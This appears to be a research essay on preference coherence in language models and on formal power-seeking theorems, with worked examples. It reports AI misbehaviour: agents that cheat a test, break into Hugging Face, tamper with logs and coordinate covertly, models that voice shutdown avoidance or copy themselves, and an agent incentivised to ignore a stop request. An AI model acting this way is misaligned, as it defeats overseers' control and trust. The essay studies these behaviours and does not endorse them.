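The most cited evidence that language models have consistent preferences comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues' *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. They then asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, usually asking about each pair ten times in each order. They fitted the answers with a statistical model in which each outcome's utility is normally distributed around an average. The predicted chance of choosing the first of two outcomes is $\Phi(d/s)$, where $d$ is the first outcome's average utility minus the second's, $s$ is the square root of the sum of their variances, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

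Larger models had more consistent preferences. The chance that a model's preferences among three random outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1% for the largest models, compared with 25% if coin tosses decided each pair. The fitted utilities also predicted larger models' choices better. When Mazeika and colleagues offered lotteries, larger models valued them closer to their expected utility. Simple probes could predict the utilities from larger models' activations, so the activations contain this information, whether or not the models use it to choose.

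When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. That is well above chance if there are many options, but a model's stated ranking still often fails to predict its free choice.

Mazeika and colleagues list only chat and instruction-tuned models, so these results can't show which training objective makes preferences consistent. They suggest that larger models' utilities resemble one another because the models were pretrained on similar data, but they didn't test base models. One of their experiments shows that reward isn't necessary. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to predict the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, using prediction loss on the answers and a second term that kept the model's internal states close to those of the original. Its agreement with the assembly's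 majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. A consistent set of answers therefore isn't evidence that a model maximizes a reward.

Mazeika and colleagues' treatment of uncertain answers is also open to doubt. When a choice is close, some models always pick option A, or always option B, whichever outcome it is. Averaging over both orders turns this into a 50–50 split, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as indifference. Averaging does make the fitted utilities more accurate, but a model that can't compare two outcomes might answer in the same way. Distinguishing indifference from an inability to compare would take Thornley's test of slightly improving one of the outcomes.

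Chawla and colleagues go too far in treating their results as evidence against single-utility models like this one. The rule they tested holds when every item has the same noise, but Mazeika and colleagues let the noise vary, and a single utility function can then break the rule. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. The formula then gives a 92% chance of choosing A over B, 63% for B over C, and only 74% for A over C.

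A true cycle, in which the model usually picks A over B, B over C and C over A, is harder to reconcile with the formula, which always favours the outcome with the higher average. Chawla and colleagues found one when they asked GPT-OSS 20B whom a runaway car should hit. It chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

### Scale, reasoning and reinforcement learning

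Fitting a utility function to a fixed list of outcomes is an easy test to pass. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, use a harder one. They took 100 of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each. If a model prefers an outcome to some statement, it should also prefer a better version of that outcome. They counted how often a model's chance of choosing the outcome never fell as the outcome improved:

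| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Consistency didn't rise steadily with size, and the smallest model with reasoning scored higher than the largest without it. A model fails the test if it shows a single small dip across seven versions, but passes if it rejects all seven every time. The scores are therefore better for comparing models than for judging how incoherent any one of them is.

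*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), by contrast, found that the coherence and strength of models' preferences increased with capability. It had 20 models choose between tasks and then carry out the ones they chose. The models also chose shorter tasks when the work was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative. These results don't directly conflict with those of Ajayi and colleagues, because a more capable model could rank a fixed set of options more consistently and still fail to apply the same values to altered versions of those options.

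Also, even if a utility function fits a model's stated preferences well, those preferences may not motivate its behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices, and at least 88.9% for every model and topic, but the study reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour. Choices with consequences are better evidence of what a model will do than stated preferences are.

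The effect of reinforcement learning on consistency is unclear. Ajayi and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in finished models, which doesn't isolate what reinforcement learning changed. The o3 checkpoints that Højmark and colleagues studied increasingly sided with the grader, so reinforcement learning can shift what a model favours. But that experiment didn't test for cycles in the model's preferences or test improved versions of the same outcome. Running those tests on a base model and on successive checkpoints would show whether reinforcement learning makes preferences more consistent. It would help to include outcomes that the reward never distinguished, since a model can behave optimally on the training tasks however it ranks them.

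## Power-seeking theorems

Coherence theorems leave open what an agent wants. Power-seeking theorems concern how agents tend to behave when nobody knows what they want. They formalize instrumental convergence, the idea that money, information and continued existence help with so many different goals that agents with very different goals will seek them. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the informal argument well known. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the first formal theory of how optimal policies tend to behave across reward functions. (The lead author is the same Alex Turner who later argued that reward is not the optimization target.)

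### Power as average optimal value

The setting is a Markov decision process with finitely many states, in which reward depends only on the state. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 determines how much the future counts: a reward $t$ steps from now is worth $\gamma^t$ times as much as the same reward now. Let $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ be the highest expected total reward that any policy can get from state $s$ under the reward function $R$. The power of a state is an average of this value over reward functions drawn from some distribution $D$:

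$$\mathrm{POWER}_D(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front keeps the number finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

Suppose a robot stands between two one-way doors. If it goes through the left door, it switches off for good. The right door leads to a hallway, from which it can enter a workshop or a storeroom, where it then stays forever. Each state has a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The "off" state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, while the hallway has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

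A robot that cares only about its long-run average reward should go wherever the reward is highest. Each of the three end states is equally likely to be the best, and two of them are on the right, so two thirds of reward functions favour the right door. If the robot discounts the future, the hallway's own reward also matters, and the share that favours the right door is

$$\frac12 + \frac{\gamma}{6}.$$

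At $\gamma = 0.9$ it is 65%. At $\gamma = 0$ it is exactly 50%, because a robot that maximizes only the next state's reward compares a single reward draw for each choice. The tendency to keep options open therefore comes entirely from giving weight to rewards in later states.

### Counting permutations

The theorems do not depend on uniform rewards. They start from any reward function and consider its permutations, the functions that assign the same numbers to the states in a different order. Here are the permutations of the rewards 3, 2 and 1 over the robot's end states:

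| Off | Workshop | Storeroom | Best door in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Left |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Left |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Right |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Right |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Right |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Right |

Whenever the left door is best, swapping the rewards of "off" and "workshop" makes the right door best. The swap pairs every permutation that favours the left door with a different one that favours the right, so at most half of the permutations favour the left.

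Turner and colleagues generalize this argument. Each policy has a list of how often it visits each state, with later visits discounted. Action $a$ offers a copy of the options of action $a'$ if swapping some pairs of states turns every list available after $a'$ into a list available after $a$. If it does, and the agent can reach the states behind each action only by taking that action now, then for every reward function, at least as many of its permutations make $a$ strictly better than $a'$ as make $a'$ strictly better than $a$. This is what "most reward functions" means in the theorem. Likewise, a state that offers a copy of another state's options has at least as much power under most permutations.

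If the robot could go left and come back, going left would close off nothing, so the condition about reaching states would fail and the theorem would not apply. Exact copies are also rare in messy environments, so Turner and colleagues prove a second result for agents that maximize long-run average reward. If there are at least two states in which an agent can stay forever, then for each of them, at least as many permutations favour ending up elsewhere as favour ending up there.

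This second result applies equally to shutdown and to any one spot on the workshop floor. Unlike a spot on the floor, though, shutdown is permanent when the model represents it as a state with no exit. Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown. They conjecture that optimal policies with $\gamma$ near 1 also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

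### Retargetability

Real agents are rarely optimal, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition. Let $\theta$ be whatever sets a decision procedure's target, such as a reward function, and let $p(B \mid \theta)$ be the probability that the procedure brings about an outcome in the set $B$. The procedure is $n$-retargetable from another set $A$ to $B$ if, whenever $\theta$ makes $A$ more likely than $B$, there are $n$ ways of permuting $\theta$ that make $B$ more likely than $A$. The results must all be different and must stay within the range of targets under consideration. It follows that among the permutations of any $\theta$, at least $n$ times as many favour $B$ as favour $A$.

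For example, suppose the robot reaches its highest-reward end state 80% of the time and each of the other two 10%. If "off" has the highest reward, the robot switches off with probability 0.8. Swapping that reward with the workshop's or the storeroom's lowers the probability to 0.1. The robot is therefore 2-retargetable, and under four of the six permutations of the rewards it is still more likely to stay on than to switch off. A robot that always goes left, whatever its rewards, is not retargetable, so the theorem does not cover it.

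A whole training process can also count as the decision procedure, with the developers' reward function as $\theta$ and the trained agent's behaviour as the outcome. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which a player collects items from a series of rooms. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explored too poorly to leave the first room under any of the rewards they considered. A better algorithm can find a sword in another room, so if it stays in the first room because keys earn more than swords, swapping the two rewards makes it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training is generally more retargetable, because developers value algorithms that can learn many tasks.

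The prediction depends on what the permutations rearrange. Suppose a player has five possible first moves and dies unless it climbs down. If rewards attach to the first move, four fifths of the permutations give the highest reward to a move other than climbing down, so most agents die. If rewards attach to the situation the player ends up in, most permutations give the highest reward to a situation the player can reach only by surviving, because survival leads to many more situations than death does. Most agents then climb down.

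### Goals that fit the training data

Training rules out many goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) ask whether the tendency to seek power still holds among the goals that remain, in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that an agent learns a goal, which they represent as a reward function. The remaining goals, called training-compatible, are those under which all the agent's actions in the states it visited during training are optimal.

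The agent then enters a new situation, from which it cannot reach any state it saw in training. It can shut down and receive the shutdown state's reward once, or carry on and reach states that it can revisit indefinitely. No reward is negative. A revisitable state counts towards the result if the discounted number of visits to it exceeds 1. For a state that the agent reaches after ten steps and never leaves, this number is 3.9 at $\gamma = 0.9$ but only 0.67 at $\gamma = 0.8$, so the result requires that the agent not discount future rewards too heavily.

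If shutdown is optimal, its one-off reward must exceed that of every state that counts, since repeated visits to that state would otherwise be worth more. Swapping the shutdown reward with the reward of any such state makes avoiding shutdown the better choice. The agent saw neither state in training, so the swap doesn't change its behaviour there. With $n$ states that count, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals therefore favour avoiding shutdown, or nine in ten when $n = 9$.

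Krakovna and Kramar's argument depends most on one of their stated simplifying assumptions, that training selects evenly among the compatible goals. Their own example casts doubt on it. In the game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. This is good evidence that training can leave a goal underdetermined. But the agent had learned a simple goal that carried over from the familiar levels. A goal drawn evenly from all assignments of reward to unseen states would have given it no particular reason to head for the end of the level.

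### Outcome reward uses one reward function

Unlike next-token prediction, reward maximization meets the premise that an agent's actions change which states it can reach later, sometimes irreversibly. Other premises hold less well for reward maximization. The optimality theorems assume that the agent sees the full state, and Turner and Tadepalli do not see how to apply their result to partly observed environments with infinitely many states.

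The main obstacle to applying the theorem is that developers choose the reward function they train on. Suppose a robot can either switch off or stay on and reach any of 1,000 end states, and its developers give it a reward of 1 for being off and 0 for everything else. This function has 1,001 permutations, and 1,000 of them make staying on optimal. The theorem is correct, but the optimal policy for the function the developers chose is to switch off. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward and that some permutations are more likely than others in practice, but add that it may still be hard to specify a reward that does not favour harmful power-seeking.

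When the reward function is known, working out the incentive directly is better than counting permutations, because it requires no claim about most reward functions. Suppose a coding agent earns 1 for fixing a bug, and an operator asks it to stop halfway through. Stopping earns 0, while ignoring the request and finishing the job earns 0.9 on average, so the best policy is to ignore the request. Developers can add a penalty for this, but if graders notice only 10% of cases, the penalty has to exceed 9 to make stopping the better choice. The incentive also disappears if the request arrives after the agent has finished, because nothing it does then affects its reward.

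If training never includes a request to stop, an agent that would stop gets the same reward as one that would not. Krakovna and Kramar analyse this case. Whether the agent would stop then depends on how the network generalizes, which cannot be determined by counting reward functions.

### Does the number of states matter?

The philosopher David Thorstad first set out his objections to these theorems in a working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). The fuller version, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), includes a thought experiment that shows how much depends on how a model divides the world into states.

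A variant of this example replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the robot does harmless things such as counting sheep. The robot can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland has 1,000 states and the right-hand door still leads to two end states, then with independent rewards the best state is in Dreamland 99.8% of the time. By the theorem's reasoning, most agents would voluntarily shut themselves in Dreamland.

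Thorstad argues that a defender of the theorem has two options, each with a problem. The defender can accept the prediction, but then developers have an easy fix for the danger. Or the defender can say that a sophisticated agent would notice that all the dream states are much alike and value them similarly. In that case, the number of states does not determine how an agent chooses, so shutdown being a single state is no reason to expect agents to avoid it.

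The second answer seems right, and it undermines the count. But an agent that cares about the state of the workshop still has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can affect the workshop while switched on and cannot affect it from Dreamland. This argument depends on what trained agents come to care about, and the theorems were supposed to make that information unnecessary.

Thorstad's other main objection is that permutations have no influence on an agent. If a robot values being off at 3 and every other state at 2 or less, it will switch off, however many permutations of its values would make it stay on. The permutations are relevant only if the robot could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad gives the example of a person deciding whether to help an old woman across the street or rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the possible actions would mean that most permutations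 of the person's values favour a crime, but it would not make the person any more likely to commit one.

Defenders can reply that training may favour dangerous goals for reasons unrelated to counting. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that an agent with misaligned goals could behave well in training because it expects supervisors to penalize anything else. It would then earn high reward, and training would reinforce the goals that led it to behave well. This argument requires an agent that already has such goals and understands that it is in training. Unlike the theorems, it describes a particular process that researchers can look for in experiments.

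Thorstad also distinguishes between wanting some power and wanting enough of it to disempower humanity. Most people want money, for example, but few would rob a bank to get it, even if they were sure of getting away with it. Showing that an agent would avoid shutdown does even less to show that it would cause a catastrophe, because shutdown avoidance mainly explains why an agent already seeking control would be hard to stop.

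Thorstad reports asking GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, as evidence that AI systems will have this kind of restraint. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The answer shows that the model can recognize a bad plan when someone describes one, but it is weak evidence of restraint because models' stated preferences don't reliably predict what they do on long tasks.

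### Is power worth its price?

Something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that being a billionaire would help with most people's goals, yet most people reasonably don't try to become one, because it would take time and they might fail. An agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to gather resources first.

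Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random, and uses decision theory to work out which choices become more likely than chance. He finds three biases: towards actions that leave less to luck, towards keeping its current desires, and towards actions that allow more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement. One critic replied on LessWrong that Gallow's models contain no actions that resemble acquiring resources, so they could not have revealed a bias towards doing so. The bias towards later choices is close to what Turner and colleagues call power, but Gallow denies that it amounts to power in the ordinary sense, because extra options can take time to consider and can provoke resentment from people who have fewer.

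In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) responds to Gallow and Thorstad and defends part of the original idea. Tarsney considers an agent that maximizes expected utility, with a utility function drawn from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike. The agent chooses between two positions, each of which lets it bring about certain lotteries over outcomes. If one position offers every lottery the other does and some more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If that position extends the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept some risk to reach it. Survival roughly meets the first condition, since an agent that survives can usually get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing.

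Most real choices involve trade-offs, and for these Tarsney proves a negative result. Suppose ten outcomes are possible. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them and leave the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 3/12 and leave the rest at 1/12 each.

| Agent | Expected utility if it can rule out one outcome | Expected utility if it can boost one outcome |
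|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0, the rest 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, the rest 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of all agents without some information about their goals. For example, an easily pleased agent prefers a position that protects it against the one bad outcome, while a demanding agent prefers a position that gives it a better chance of the one good outcome, so no single ranking of the two positions predicts both choices.

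The exception is an agent with a realistic chance of near-total control over what happens. Having such control is better than nearly any other position for almost any utility function, so Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to predict more about agents that could achieve it than about agents in a world of many roughly equal powers. Tarsney leaves open whether the goals of real AI systems will be even roughly random. Power in this sense need not come at anyone's expense. For example, if each person in a group of friends would accept any pizza toppings another suggested, each has complete power over the toppings.

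Turner's later position is closer to his critics' than the titles of his papers suggest. He now argues that instrumental convergence depends on how an AI makes decisions, not only on the world. The world determines which plans are available and how well each would work. If the best safe plan for a project succeeds 60% of the time and a dangerous one succeeds 90% of the time, the 30-point gap is a fact about the world, but whether an agent accepts the lower success rate for the sake of safety depends on the agent.

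Turner also distinguishes instrumental convergence, the claim that most goals favour similar actions, from the claim that most plans for achieving some very difficult goal are dangerous. People often confuse the two. The second claim still assumes that the AI picks its plan from some particular distribution over successful plans, even though it seems to avoid questions about the AI's goals. Retargetability is likewise a property of the decision procedure, so someone has to show that a given AI has it.

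### A predictor has no options to keep open

Turner and colleagues call two actions equivalent if they lead to the same next states with the same probabilities. In pretraining, all forecasts are equivalent because the next context comes from the existing text. Every forecast therefore leads to a state with the same power, and none keeps more options open than another.

Rewards in the theorem depend only on states, while the log score depends on the forecast. We can fix this mismatch by making the latest forecast part of the state, so that different forecasts lead to different states. The same continuations follow every forecast, so the options after one are a copy of the options after any other. Since no forecast leaves more options than another, the theorem predicts no tendency to favor one over another.

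Prediction loss also does not reward a network for remaining in use. A pretrained model can still write text in which a character seeks power, but it does so because its training text makes such writing likely.

### Varying the text instead of the reward

Turner and Tadepalli suggest that their theorem might apply to other kinds of machine learning, but they analyse only planning and reinforcement learning. The following application to pretraining, which is not theirs, treats the training corpus as the target $\theta$ and text sampled from the model as the outcome.

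Suppose a corpus contains 100 transcripts in which someone asks an assistant to stop. The assistant stops in 70 of them, argues in 20 and carries on in 10. Samples from a perfect predictor will continue such a transcript in the same proportions. Permuting the three endings gives six possible corpora, including the original. In two of them, the assistant stops 70% of the time. In the other four, it stops 10% or 20% of the time, so a model trained on one of these will usually write that the assistant argues or carries on. Pretraining is therefore 2-retargetable from stopping to not stopping. It is about as retargetable as a process can be, because a good predictor reproduces whatever regularities developers put into its data.

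So the theorem applies, and it shows that most of the permuted corpora produce models that don't stop. But that is no reason to expect the same of a model trained on human text. People wrote the transcripts rather than shuffling endings at random, and how an assistant responds to a request depends on what the request means. A permuted corpus could arise, but only in a world where people write "please stop" and then usually describe being ignored.

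The result also depends on having picked three sensible endings in advance. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible strings of 100 tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish. If we permute whole strings instead of the three endings, a typical corpus is gibberish too, and a model trained on it will produce gibberish. The larger set of outcomes, which the theorem favours, then consists of gibberish rather than power-seeking. The same ambiguity arose in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where permuting rewards over moves and permuting them over final situations gave opposite predictions.

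Power-seeking is more likely in human text than in a random corpus, because human text describes many people who want money and resist interference, and includes stories about machines that do the same. How often a pretrained model writes such behaviour, and in response to which prompts, depends on that content. Researchers can measure this, but they can't derive it by counting possible corpora.

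### Which stage of training gets the credit?

Experiments on trained models can show whether the models seek things like resources or continued operation, and sometimes which stage of training makes this more common. They do not test the theorems directly, because no experiment samples agents with random goals.

In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic asked language models about their goals, comparing models of different sizes and with different amounts of training on human preferences. Larger models more often expressed a desire to acquire resources and preserve their goals, and more preference training increased the stated desire to avoid shutdown. We can reasonably attribute the second change to preference training, because the amount of it varied. But preference training rewards answers that people like, often within a single reply, so a model has little opportunity to learn from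 it that staying switched on helps with a long task. The study also recorded only stated desires, and its models are now long out of date.

In 2025 Yufei He and colleagues compared models trained mainly on human preferences with models such as OpenAI's o1, whose developers used reinforcement learning heavily to improve problem-solving. They reported cases in which a model assigned to make money also tried to copy itself. This is closer to an instrumental drive, because the copying is a means to an assigned goal. However, the models also differed in pretraining data, size and design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of outcome reward. Højmark and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing checkpoints of o3, but they measured whether the model sided with its grader, not whether it sought resources or avoided shutdown.

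The most serious evidence comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. Two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then spent days working together to try to get the scoring system to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another communicated through an unsanctioned channel, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. At least one agent recognized the activity as malicious and declined to take part.

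The agents gained access and information that nobody had given them, apparently because these would help them score well. This is instrumental behaviour in the ordinary sense. It also weakens Thorstad's argument from models' moral understanding, because models that could explain why a break-in was wrong still took part in one.

It is harder to tell which stage of training was responsible, because the agents had gone through both pretraining and reinforcement learning, and the investigation did not compare them with versions that had gone through only one. Their interest in the scoring fits the trend that Højmark and colleagues found in o3, which makes outcome reward the more likely source of the motive. Pretraining probably supplied much of the knowledge of computer systems that the attack needed.

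The incident also doesn't illustrate the theorems, which concern tendencies shared by agents with many different goals. These agents were all taking the same test and mostly seem to have had the same goal. Their behaviour is easier to explain by the incentive that one score created, as with the coding agent that ignores a request to stop. To find evidence of a more general drive, researchers would have to give agents many unrelated goals and check whether they seek extra access for most of those goals, including when doing so takes extra time or risks failure.

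## Training that combines both objectives, and predictions that change what they predict

Most language models in use don't fit either objective exactly. Reward training starts from a pretrained model and often penalizes it for diverging from that starting point. The text that a model learns to predict comes largely from people with goals. People who read a forecast may act on it, which can change the event it describes. Each of these facts changes which premises hold.

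### Reward with a penalty for drifting

Let $\pi_0$ be the pretrained model's distribution over answers, $r(x)$ the reward for answer $x$, and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. The penalized objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy is

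$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Substituting $\pi^*$ into the objective turns it into

$$J(\pi) = \beta\left[\log Z - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)\right].$$

$Z$ doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so every other policy does worse.

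Suppose a pretrained model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.9 and the right one with probability 0.1. The wrong answer has reward 0, the right one has reward 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The right answer's weight rises to $0.1 \times e^2 \approx 0.739$ while the wrong one's stays at 0.9, so the best policy gives the right answer with probability 0.739/1.639, or about 0.45. This policy scores 0.247 on the penalized objective, compared with 0.1 for the unchanged pretrained model. Always giving the right answer scores −0.15, because the penalty for moving that far from the pretrained model is $0.5 \times \ln 10 \approx 1.15$.

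| $\beta$ | Factor $e^{1/\beta}$ | Chance of the right answer under the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 55 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.9996 |

Korbak, Perez and Buckley read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the pretrained model as the prior. At $\beta = 0.5$, the reward acts like evidence that favours the right answer by 7.4 to 1. They conclude that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for thinking about fine-tuning. How well selection theorems apply depends largely on $\beta$, because with a small enough penalty the choice between these two answers is nearly the same as with reward alone.

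### Which premises survive the penalty?

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same formula for an agent's whole trajectory. When outcomes are partly random, the agent controls only its own choices, so the formula applies to each choice separately, with $r$ replaced by the expected later reward minus later penalties.

The coding agent succeeds with probability 0.9 if it runs the tests first and 0.4 if it patches immediately. If the pretrained model runs the tests first 10% of the time and $\beta$ is 0.5, the best penalized policy does so only 23% of the time. That policy succeeds with probability 0.52, a regret of 43%. The agent would therefore fail the low-regret premise of the world-model theorems even if it had exact estimates of both success rates and training had worked perfectly.

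An observer can still work out the difference between the two success rates from the policy's choices. The log odds of running the tests rise by 1, from −2.2 to −1.2, and multiplying that increase by $\beta$ gives the difference, 0.5. (This step is not in Korbak, Perez and Buckley's paper.) An agent that always picks the better option reveals only which one is better. But this method works only if the policy is exactly optimal for the penalized objective and the observer knows both $\pi_0$ and $\beta$.

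The penalty can also make false the power-seeking theorems' premise that changing the reward changes the behaviour. Suppose a pretrained robot switches off 90% of the time and goes to a workshop or a storeroom 5% of the time each. Exactly one of these three end states earns a reward of 1. At $\beta = 0.5$, the robot still switches off 68% of the time when the reward is in the workshop, so switching off is the most likely result wherever the reward is. At $\beta = 0.1$, it goes to the workshop more than 99% of the time. Below a $\beta$ of about 0.35, two of the three possible placements of the reward make the robot more likely to stay on than to switch off, and Turner and Tadepalli's retargetability condition holds again.

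| Premise | Strong penalty | Weak penalty | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions can change later states | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Low regret | Fails where the pretrained model rarely acts well | Can hold | Can hold |
| No needless randomness | Fails | Fails among answers with equal rewards | Undetermined among answers with equal rewards |
| A different reward changes the behaviour | Can fail | Can hold | Can hold |
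| The reward doesn't depend on the policy | Fails | Fails | Holds |

The last row matters because adding the penalty to the reward gives $r + \beta(\log \pi_0 - \log \pi)$, which changes whenever the policy does. A theorem about optimal policies for a fixed reward therefore doesn't cover this reward.

Whether this holds in practice depends on whether training finds the good policy. When the network is limited, a weak penalty can also make answers less varied. In principle, correct answers with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had in the pretrained model, and as $\beta$ shrinks, the best policy approaches the pretrained model restricted to correct answers. But a network may be unable to represent that policy. Dymetman compares two candidates on a question with three correct answers. One is right 93% of the time and spreads its probability over all three much as the pretrained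 model did. The other is right 98% of the time but gives a single answer 88% of the time. From Dymetman's numbers, the narrow candidate scores higher on the objective once $\beta$ falls below about 0.064. This may help to explain why models trained on right-or-wrong rewards often lose variety in their answers.

### How strong is the penalty in practice?

Published reports differ in how they use the drift penalty. Many of them use GRPO, a method that samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) includes the penalty directly in GRPO's loss. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), on a later model from the same company, finds that the best penalty strength varies by domain, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), from a smaller developer, describes training without the penalty because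 the pretrained copy wouldn't fit in memory alongside the model.

*CARE-RFT* (2026) finds that models improve more on a mathematics benchmark without the usual penalty, but that the penalty preserves calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) and factual reliability.

Even a strong penalty can fail to keep a model close to its starting point if developers keep replacing the reference model. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) analyses training in rounds, where each round penalizes drift from the previous round's result. In the example with $\beta = 0.5$, the chance of the right answer rises from 0.10 to 0.45 after one round, 0.86 after two and 0.98 after three. Someone who knows only $\beta$, and not the number of rounds, would badly underestimate how far the model can move.

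Even without the penalty, the pretrained model still has an influence. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes GRPO as selection that shifts probability from below-average to above-average kinds of answer. GRPO can only reinforce answers the model already produces.

### Goals of the author, goals of the network

A pretrained model predicts text written by people with goals, so its output can look goal-directed even though its predictions did not affect the text it was predicting in training. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that language models sometimes infer partial representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions because these help to predict the next word. On this account, the goals belong to the author or character and need not be the network's own.

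*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from the base model of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model continued a story in which Linda wants David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, and he writes her a lukewarm reference. The same network predicted both characters, whose goals conflict.

The distinction affects which premises hold. Suppose a corpus contains work logs from two equally common kinds of engineer. Careful ones run the tests first on 90% of bugs, and hurried ones on 10%. If a log begins with the engineer running the tests first on a bug, a perfect predictor assigns a 90% probability that the engineer is careful and an 82% probability that they will run the tests first on the next bug. If a prompt states that the engineer is hurried, the second probability falls to 10%, although running the tests first is still the better choice.

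If someone carries out the fixes the model writes, they work 85% of the time with the careful engineer in the prompt (a regret of 6%) and 45% of the time with the hurried one (a regret of 50%). The network's prediction loss is as low as possible in both cases. Low regret is therefore a property of the network together with a prompt. Evaluators applying a theorem about capable agents should test that combination, and the theorem's conclusion then applies to the same combination. A prompt that introduces an engineer with false beliefs could lead to choices that imply false probabilities, even if the network also represents the true ones.

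Marks, Lindsey and Olah propose that this picture mostly survives later training, which refines one character, the assistant. Some of the evidence they collect is hard to explain otherwise. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code also start expressing a desire to harm people, but they don't if the prompts in training explicitly ask for insecure code. The code is essentially the same, so the difference seems to lie in what it implies about the kind of character who would write it. Researchers found a feature (a pattern in the model's activations) in GPT-4o that strongly controls this effect and also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text.

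Other evidence counts against treating a finished assistant as a pure predictor. In one test, a user's message promises the assistant a pleasant task if a coin lands heads and a harmful one if it lands tails, and the text stops just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants, it gave substantially higher probability to whichever result led to the preferred task, while the base model typically stayed near 50%.

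A good predictor has no reason to expect coins to favour the assistant. The tilt also appears in the user's words, which the assistant's training doesn't normally score, so it must come from how that training generalized. Marks, Lindsey and Olah consider several explanations, including that the network has acquired preferences of its own and that the assistant's traits carry over into everything the network writes. They don't think the current evidence is enough to decide between them. I would add that a forecast biased towards a preferred result is no longer the forecast that the theorems about optimal prediction describe.

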